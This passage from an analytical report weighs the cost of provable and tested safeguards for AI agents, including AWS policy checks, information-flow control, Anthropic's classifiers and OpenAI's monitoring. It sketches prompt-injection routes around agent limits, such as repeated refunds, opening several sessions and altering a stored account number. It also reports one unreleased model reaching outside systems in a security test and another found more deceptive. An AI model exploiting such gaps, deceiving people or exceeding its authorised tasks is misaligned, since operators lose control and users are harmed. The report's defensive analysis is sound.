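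1. The customer uploads the policy. The system extracts logical rules and a list of variables, which the customer reviews and tests.
2. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into values of those variables.
3. A reasoning program works out whether the translated answer agrees with the rules or contradicts them, and reports which rules it used.
4. The customer's own software decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask the user to clarify.

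Suppose a policy grants parental leave only to full-time staff with at least 12 months of service, and a chatbot tells a full-time employee who joined eight months ago that she can take leave. The language model translates this as "full-time: yes; months of service: 8; eligible: yes", and the program can prove that the translation contradicts the policy. But the proof applies only to the translation. If the language model wrongly records 18 months of service, the program will correctly prove that the mistranslated statement is consistent with the policy.

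The proof also doesn't cover anything for which the policy has no variable. In AWS's own example, a student claims to be allowed to hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The system may mark this claim as valid if no variable records whether the note is genuine. A weak specification for a computer program has the same problem, but here the specification comes from a document written for people.

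AWS claims "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct answers, both in its launch announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), and ten months later in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). The 99% is a maximum, and a customer with a badly written policy could get much lower accuracy.

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a paper by Amazon staff (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), reports a more precise figure of above 99% soundness on its benchmarks. This means that the method almost never calls an invalid statement valid. To achieve this, it can translate the same text several times and check that the translations have the same meaning. But soundness does not measure lost coverage, which here is the share of correct answers that the checker fails to approve.

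The checks also add a delay that grows with the number of variables, and they need a complete answer, so the chatbot cannot display its text as it writes. They support only US English and cannot process some complex rules. AWS charges for every request, even when the translation turns out to be ambiguous. It recommends the checks for regulated industries such as healthcare and finance, where a wrong answer can have legal consequences and customers have more reason to pay for the checks.

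The checks report their findings but do not block answers themselves. An operator can therefore run them alongside an existing chatbot without reducing the range of questions it answers, or withhold answers only on subjects where mistakes have serious consequences. If the operator ignores the findings, the person using the chatbot gains nothing from the proof.

### Rules for what agents may do

AWS also sells fixed rules for agents as part of its AgentCore platform. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced their full release in March. A gateway intercepts each request an agent makes to a tool and checks it against the customer's policies before letting it through. The policies can depend on who is using the agent, which tool it wants and what it proposes to do. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS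 argues that security engineers should treat a language model as "an untrusted actor" because nobody can guarantee its decisions in advance.

As in Moon and Varshney's design for a provably contained agent, the gateway cannot stop an action that reaches a tool by another route.

Customers can write the rules in a formal language called Cedar or describe them in English and have the system translate them. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, automated reasoning then checks whether the translated rules permit too much, forbid too much or contain a condition that can never be met. For example, it could detect a rule that applies only to refunds both below $100 and above $500. It could not detect that somebody typed $5,000 instead of $500, because either limit is sensible and only the customer knows which one is right.

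Some rules depend on what happened earlier in a session. A customer can require approval before a transfer, limit how many times an agent performs an action, or cap total spending. Suppose a shop allows its agent to make refunds of up to $200. An attacker who injects an instruction could still obtain ten refunds of $150 each, but a budget of $500 per session would block the fourth. Because the budget covers only one session, another limit would be needed against an attacker who can open several.

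Such rules can leave an agent almost as useful as it would be without them. If the shop's agent never has a good reason to refund more than $200, the limit blocks no legitimate work. But the guarantee is narrower than that of information-flow control, since an attacker can still cause any action that the rules permit. AWS doesn't report how many tasks its customers' agents fail to complete because of the rules.

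Since June 2026, customers have been able to combine these rules with AWS's filters for prompt injection and sensitive data (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). For example, a rule can block a tool when a filter gives the request a high score for a suspected attack. The software always applies the rule the same way, but the score comes from an empirical safeguard, so the rule lets an attack through if the filter misses it.

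| Product | Proved | Enforced by fixed rules | Only tested | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockdown Mode | No published proof | Limits on browsing, downloads and other tools | The model's resistance to injections | Personal users, even for one chat; administrators in managed workspaces |
| Codex site list | No published proof | Permitted sites and types of request | The model's resistance to injections | The developer |
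| Automated Reasoning checks | Whether a translated answer agrees with the translated policy | Nothing, because the checks only report | The translations | The company that runs the chatbot |
| AgentCore policy | The absence of certain faults in the rules | Which requests reach a tool | Attack scores and translations from English | The company that runs the agent |

### Information-flow control and the market

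None of the four products uses full information-flow control. Microsoft researchers built FIDES and Google researchers helped build CaMeL, but the published measurements for both come from benchmarks, not from customers' work.

An AgentCore customer could approximate information-flow control with a rule that blocks outgoing messages once an agent has opened a web page, much like the withdrawal of tools that Dongol studied. Because this rule depends only on the order of events, it would also block messages that the web page had not influenced, some of which full information-flow control would allow.

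One possible reason that companies have not sold stronger guarantees more widely is that the guarantees make agents much less useful. Few businesses would buy an agent that fails half the tasks it used to complete. But the designs are also immature. CaMeL and FIDES date only from 2025, and the newer ELBA already loses far fewer tasks than CaMeL, so companies may be waiting for a better design rather than rejecting the idea. The absence of a product is therefore weak evidence that customers would refuse to accept a less useful agent in exchange for stronger guarantees.

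Sales of existing products are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Amazon names Thomson Reuters, Workday and other organisations as users of AgentCore, but the list covers the whole platform, which also provides memory and testing tools, so it does not show how many of them use the policy rules or how strict their rules are. Suppliers also choose which figures to publish, and they have little reason to disclose how many tasks their protections prevent.

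### The falling cost of tested safeguards

Any provable restriction has to be weighed against empirical safeguards that may have much smaller drawbacks. Anthropic has published unusually detailed measurements of the drawbacks of one such safeguard, its constitutional classifiers, which are filters that monitor conversations with its model Claude for dangerous content, such as help with chemical weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples based on a written list of what is and is not allowed. Nobody has proved that they catch every harmful request. Anthropic runs the classifiers, and users do not control them.

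Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a first prototype that refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra computing. The research paper of the same name, also from 2025, reports results for an improved version. On 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude's website, the improved version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. It also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

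Anthropic then looked for a design that needed less computing, which it describes in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. Judging each answer together with its question made the filter more effective but increased computing by 50%. Anthropic offset this increase by using two stages. The first stage screens every exchange with a detector that adds very little computing because it reuses calculations Claude has already made. Only suspicious exchanges go to the second stage, a filter that needs more computing. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because it does not refuse anything itself.

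The new system increases computation by about 1%. During a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, whereas the 2025 version raised the refusal rate by about 0.38 percentage points. In 1,700 hours of testing, people hired to attack the system made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk weakness. All these figures come from Anthropic. The average refusal rate probably understates the loss for chemists and biologists, whose harmless questions look most like forbidden ones.

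Anthropic's 2025 paper presented the first version's added computing and refusals as low enough to make the system practical to deploy. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) stated that these same drawbacks had "limited the deployment viability" of that system. A company has an incentive to describe a drawback as acceptable while it has nothing better and as a serious problem once it has a solution. Still, the later judgement suggests that Anthropic regarded roughly a quarter more computing as a real obstacle to wide use, even with very few added refusals.

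OpenAI has accepted a computing overhead of similar size to monitor its own research. Its system also starts with low-compute detectors that read a model's internal activity, then passes suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though it varies a lot between workloads. Staff also have to respond to alerts, and OpenAI expects them to pause the flagged activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

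| Safeguard | Monitored use | Extra computing | Extra refusals or other cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional classifiers, 2025 | Conversations with Claude | 23.7% | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Constitutional classifiers, 2026 | Conversations with Claude | About 1% | 0.05% of harmless requests refused |
| OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Internal training and tests | About 20% | Staff time and paused work |

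The last two rows are not a fair comparison of efficiency because the two companies are looking for different things. OpenAI monitors for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards, which may be visible only across a long series of actions, while Anthropic's classifiers look for forbidden content in conversations. OpenAI also has a stronger reason to accept the expense, since a model that escapes its test environment could do far more damage than one bad answer. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI does not plan to pass the monitoring costs directly to customers.

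### Skills and releases given up on purpose

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, deliberately made a model worse at hacking to limit misuse. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, a relative drop of 10.5%, and its failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

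Moonshot's restriction has no proof, and the model kept most of the measured skill, scoring 81%. A model can learn much of what it needs for an attack from ordinary material on programming and networks. Users cannot switch the restriction off, as they can with Lockdown Mode, but the model's weights are public, so others can train it further. Some of the lost ability would also have helped people test their own systems for weaknesses.

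The model remained competitive despite the loss. The restricted version still scored far above its predecessor, which had scored only 33% on the same test. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), found that Kimi K3.1 Pro led open-weight models on an independent index of AI progress. Moonshot gave up some performance in an area where its new model had a large margin, which is easier than accepting a loss in the skills that most customers buy a model for.

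OpenAI has accepted delays to tighten its controls. In August 2026, after an unreleased model gained access to outside systems during a security test, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. OpenAI said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. *Path to Astra* explains that in September OpenAI concluded that its model Astra was the first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules, which meant that release required stronger safeguards.

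Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version planned for October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorised tasks. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

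These delays show that a leading company will make a substantial sacrifice for safeguards it cannot prove will work. They are weaker evidence that it would accept a lasting loss of usefulness. An agent that deceives its user or exceeds its instructions is also a bad product, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. A delay also ends when the next model arrives, but a provable restriction can block useful tasks for as long as it is in force.

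### Safety cases as an aspiration

OpenAI's guidelines for training its most advanced models indicate how far current practice is from proof. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue such training. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are organised arguments, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of model misbehaviour.

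OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It said they are difficult to make as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity. A developer may not know what a new model can do until it has trained it, whereas an aircraft engineer can often rely on well-understood physical laws and a long record of similar designs.

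By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases internally and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. This changed how the company makes decisions but did not remove the difficulty described in September. A safety case can include a mathematical proof, for instance that a sandbox blocks certain actions, but it can also rest entirely on tests and monitoring.

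## Whether the cost rules out commercial use

Current products show which losses of usefulness companies have accepted so far, but not whether a stronger guarantee could attract customers. Specialists disagree about the value of provable restrictions. Their commercial viability depends mainly on how often attacks occur, how often they succeed and who pays for the damage.

### Divided specialists

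*Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research for importance and tractability, meaning how readily research could make progress. Twelve people rated "building verifiable and robust AI architectures", and they disagreed about it more than about any other area. Their ratings typically lay about 1.6 points from the average for importance (variance 2.63) and 1.7 points for tractability (variance 2.97), compared with about 0.7 points for the oversight and monitoring of language-model agents.

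Twelve ratings are weak evidence, because two or three people with extreme views can produce a variance of that size. The number of raters differed between areas, and if people chose which areas to rate, those who chose this one may have held stronger opinions than their colleagues. The category combines provable designs with designs that are only robust, and the ratings concern research rather than sales. They also date from before Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries, which may have changed some views on tractability.

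*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that securing only the parts people can define formally would still leave an AI agent much less to exploit, even though formal verification cannot remove every risk. It also predicts that AI coding agents will make verification cheaper.

In June 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof that extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for a different approach, which is to monitor and update AI systems continuously (NIST, 2026). Results like Gödel's usually show that no fixed set of rules handles every case, but they still allow guarantees about narrow matters, such as a cap on payments.

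### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA, a British government research funder, launched its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could be economically valuable in critical industries while under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", verified software that checks what an AI proposes before letting it take effect.

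In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA also concluded that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become "less likely", and turned to making society more resilient instead. Its first applications are in cybersecurity.

ARIA moved the money because AI was improving faster than its programme director had expected, not because guarantees had proved too expensive. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, wrote that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. He expected ordinary AI development to supply many of the skills that ARIA had planned to pay for, and thought it more likely than not that he would fund none of the applicants, so ARIA cancelled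 the competition shortly before applications closed.

The loss of confidence in an agreement matters more for commercial use. If governments do not require gatekeepers, a company that installs one has to compete with companies that do not. Ammann's thesis doesn't explain why an agreement became less likely, so it is weak evidence that reduced usefulness was the obstacle.

The new plan also changes what the proofs cover. The original guarantees would have restricted a powerful AI system, whereas much of the new work uses AI to produce software and hardware with their own proofs. One ARIA-funded project, described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), is building verified software for serving language models to customers. It aims to prevent failures such as one customer's data reaching another on the same processor. Such a proof doesn't limit which questions the model can answer,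 so the customer may lose only some speed.

### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, argues for more ambitious guarantees. Testers could miss a situation in which a powerful system does serious harm, whereas a proof covers every situation that its mathematical model of the world includes. For example, a proof might show that the chance of a harmful outcome stays below a set limit compared with doing nothing.

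In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson objects that such a proof is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses. Structural engineers also use models, to estimate the forces on a building or bridge, but guaranteed safe AI requires much stronger conclusions. Dickson expects, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. For instance, a proof that an AI controller never overloads a power line would not cover a fallen tree that the model left out.

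Defenders reply that engineers use rough models to build bridges that stand for decades. A formal proof would add assurance that the builder followed the design rules, and anyone could check the proof without trusting an expert. This is a good answer where tested design rules exist, but nobody has comparable rules for how a chatbot's advice affects millions of people.

Ammann's thesis suggests a second answer, which is to plan for errors in the model. The model can include its own uncertainty, a monitor can compare the model's predictions with what happens, and a backup controller can take over if the two diverge. This suits a power grid better than an office agent, because a backup controller cannot undo some of an office agent's actions, such as sending an email.

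Omohundro, who wrote *Provably safe systems* with Tegmark, emphasised the progress of AI theorem provers in a comment on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. The forecast about proofs has held up well. But better proofs do not answer Dickson's objection, which concerns the accuracy of the model, not the difficulty of reasoning about it.

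In *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, Saxe (2026) raises a similar problem for ordinary software. Specifications never fully capture what people want, and modern programs depend on other organisations' systems, whose code outsiders cannot inspect. Saxe concludes that even a superintelligent verifier would have to make dangerous simplifications.

Dickson's objection is strong against a guarantee that an AI system will never harm anyone, and a company would be unwise to sell such a guarantee. It matters much less for a guarantee that an agent will never pay an unapproved account, because that proof needs an accurate model of the payment software, not of the economy.

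### The argument from competition

If buyers choose the most useful system, restricted systems are less useful, and nothing makes up for the difference, then restricted systems would lose their customers, however good their proofs. This argument applies only in markets where all three assumptions hold.

Some restricted systems are about as useful as unrestricted ones. Google's private keyboard models performed about as well as the models they replaced, and a verified library does the same job as an unverified one. But there is good evidence that restrictions make agents that read untrusted material less useful. On the MultiAgentDojo benchmark, even GPT-5.5 completed 20.6 fewer tasks per 100 with protection than without it.

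Whether anything repays such a loss depends on the attacks that the protection prevents. Let t be the usefulness lost per task, as a share of the value of a completed task. Let a be the share of tasks that attackers target and s the share of those attacks that succeed without protection. If protection stops every attack, it pays for itself when a successful attack costs more than

t / (a × s)

times the value of a task.

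If t = 0.206 and, purely for illustration, attackers target one task in 1,000 and succeed 1% of the time, the break-even loss is 0.206 / (0.001 × 0.01), or 20,600 times the value of a task. A company that gives its agent 100,000 tasks a month would complete 20,600 fewer of them with protection. Without protection, it should expect one successful attack a month. If each task is worth $5, protection is justified only if an attack costs the company more than $103,000.

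An agent that summarises newsletters could hardly do that much damage, but one that pays suppliers could. The table gives the break-even loss, as a multiple of a task's value, for other invented attack rates.

| Tasks attacked | 1% of attacks succeed | 10% succeed | 50% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 206,000 | 20,600 | 4,120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20,600 | 2,060 | 412 |
| 1 in 100 | 2,060 | 206 | 41 |
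| 1 in 10 | 206 | 21 | 4 |

At $5 a task, the break-even loss ranges from about $1 million in the top left corner to about $20 in the bottom right. Nobody has good figures for how often attackers target working agents, so a company could defend almost any answer by choosing its attack rate. The rates also rise with the sums an agent can move, because larger sums attract more attackers and give them more reason to keep trying.

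The formula counts a failed task as worth nothing. If a person can finish it at an extra cost of 30% of its value, t falls to about 0.062 and the break-even loss in the main example falls to 6,180. The formula also counts a small chance of a huge loss the same as a guaranteed small loss. It would be reasonable for a company that a single attack could bankrupt to pay more than the formula gives, as people do when they buy insurance.

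It often makes more sense to compare a provable restriction with an empirical safeguard than with an unprotected agent. On the figures in *The Devil is in the Context*, a buyer who switched from the filter PromptArmor to CaMeL would complete 62.5 fewer tasks in every 100 and stop five more attacks in every 100. If one task in 1,000 is under attack, the switch is worthwhile only if a successful attack costs more than 12,500 times the value of a task. An operator who already has a good filter therefore needs much more at stake than one with no protection to justify losing this many tasks for a guarantee.

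### Who bears the loss

A buyer counts only the damage it pays for. If an injected instruction makes a clinic's agent send patient records to a thief, much of the harm falls on the patients. If the clinic bears a quarter of the total loss, protection in the main example would be worthwhile for the clinic only once an attack did harm worth 82,400 tasks, compared with 20,600 for society as a whole.

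Full liability would close that gap by making the clinic or its supplier pay for all the harm. The threshold would fall below 20,600 only if courts or regulators imposed penalties larger than the harm. Liability works poorly when the company is too small to pay or when nobody can trace a leak to the agent that caused it.

*Funding Formal Methods for the Cyberpocalypse* proposes that philanthropists pay to secure products whose makers lack proper incentives to do so, such as industrial control systems and the software used by small banks and hospitals. If it is right about those incentives, serious potential harm creates a market for guarantees only if someone both bears the cost of the harm and can choose a safer product.

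### Buyers who need assurance

Some buyers cannot choose a system only by how many tasks it completes. New Lines Institute's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* argues that the difficulty of using machine learning in safety-critical work has sharply limited its economic benefits. An unrestricted system has no value to a hospital or railway that is not allowed to use it, so a restricted one can be the better choice even if it completes far fewer tasks. Ammann likewise warns that poor verification allows security incidents and also keeps people from adopting useful applications.

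Governments are the clearest example. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) calls formal methods the "gold standard" for software that needs high assurance, and describes the US government's assurance requirements for its suppliers. Idaho National Laboratory asked experts at an August 2026 workshop to consider formal methods as a source of guaranteed boundaries for AI in national security and critical infrastructure (*Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions*, 2026).

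RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes data centres that use formal methods, strict separation between components and one-way data links to protect AI models from foreign governments. RAND says developers could build them with existing technology, and recommends them for national security and emergency response. Such uses could support a specialised supplier even if most businesses found the restrictions intolerable.

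But important customers don't always wait for assurance. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) found that AI was becoming integral to US critical infrastructure faster than anyone could guard against the risks. New Lines Institute's claim that missing assurance keeps machine learning out is only partly true. Even operators of essential services may buy the more useful system and accept the risk if no rule stops them.

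### Guarding only risky actions

A company can also apply the restriction only where an attack would do serious damage. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 monthly tasks involve payments, and the one successful attack expected each month would target a payment. At the same failure rate, restricting only those 5,000 tasks loses 1,030 of them, so the break-even loss falls from 20,600 to 1,030 times the value of a task.

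Guarding a twentieth of the tasks lowers the break-even loss because harm is concentrated in those tasks. If successful attacks were equally likely and equally harmful on every kind of task, guarding a twentieth of the tasks would stop a twentieth of the damage, and the break-even loss would still be 20,600. The restrictions may also cause payment tasks to fail more often than ordinary office work, as they did with banking tasks in the tests of FIDES. If half of the guarded tasks failed, the break-even loss would be 2,500.

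The restriction has to cover every route to the guarded action. A prompt injection during an unguarded task might change a stored account number that the agent later uses for a payment. Amazon already sells selective limits in AgentCore, though their guarantees are narrower than those of full information-flow control.

### Rules that bind every seller

A company can accept a loss of usefulness more easily if its competitors have to accept it too, because buyers then cannot switch to an unrestricted rival. The economy still loses the value of the tasks the models can no longer do, so a regulator has to make much the same break-even calculation as a company, but count the harm to everyone.

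Current rules don't require developers to prove anything about their models mathematically. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines the first year of one such law, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which, as its name suggests, concerns transparency. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that run models, businesses that offer AI products, and users to secure the systems they control. A company could meet such a requirement with tested safeguards alone.

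A rule for developers would also not cover people who download a model and run it without the restriction. For agents, a rule for the businesses that deploy them would work better, because information-flow control can be used with a downloaded model too. Such a rule would still need an agreed specification. Regulators could write it so loosely that every seller could comply while customers remained exposed, or so strictly that it blocked useful work across the whole market.

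### A falling tax

Better models and designs should lower t, but they may also lower s. GPT-4.1's results in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* were t = 0.537 on MultiAgentDojo and s = 0.361. With those results, if one task in 1,000 is attacked, protection is worthwhile once a successful attack causes a loss of about 1,490 times the value of a task. For GPT-5.5, t was only 0.206, but none of the 949 attacks succeeded. Even if the true success rate were 0.3%, which is consistent with that result, the break-even loss would be about 69,000 times the value of a task.

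Protecting the newer model therefore costs less but is harder to justify commercially, at least against those attacks. New attacks could reverse that conclusion. If an adaptive attacker succeeds against the newer model 10% of the time, the break-even loss is 2,060. A company has little reason to adopt a guarantee if it expects only familiar attacks, but it may have a strong reason if it expects determined attackers.

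Specifications and proofs add a mostly one-off cost. Suppose writing them costs as much as 10,000 completed tasks are worth. Spread over a year, this adds only 0.008 of a task's value to the cost of each task for a company with 100,000 tasks a month. For a company with 1,000 tasks a month, it adds 0.83, four times the usefulness tax. Cheaper proofs therefore help small customers most, unless a supplier can spread the work across many of them. Keles reports a surge in verification start-ups and argues that AI is making verification easier while rising cybersecurity risk makes it more valuable.
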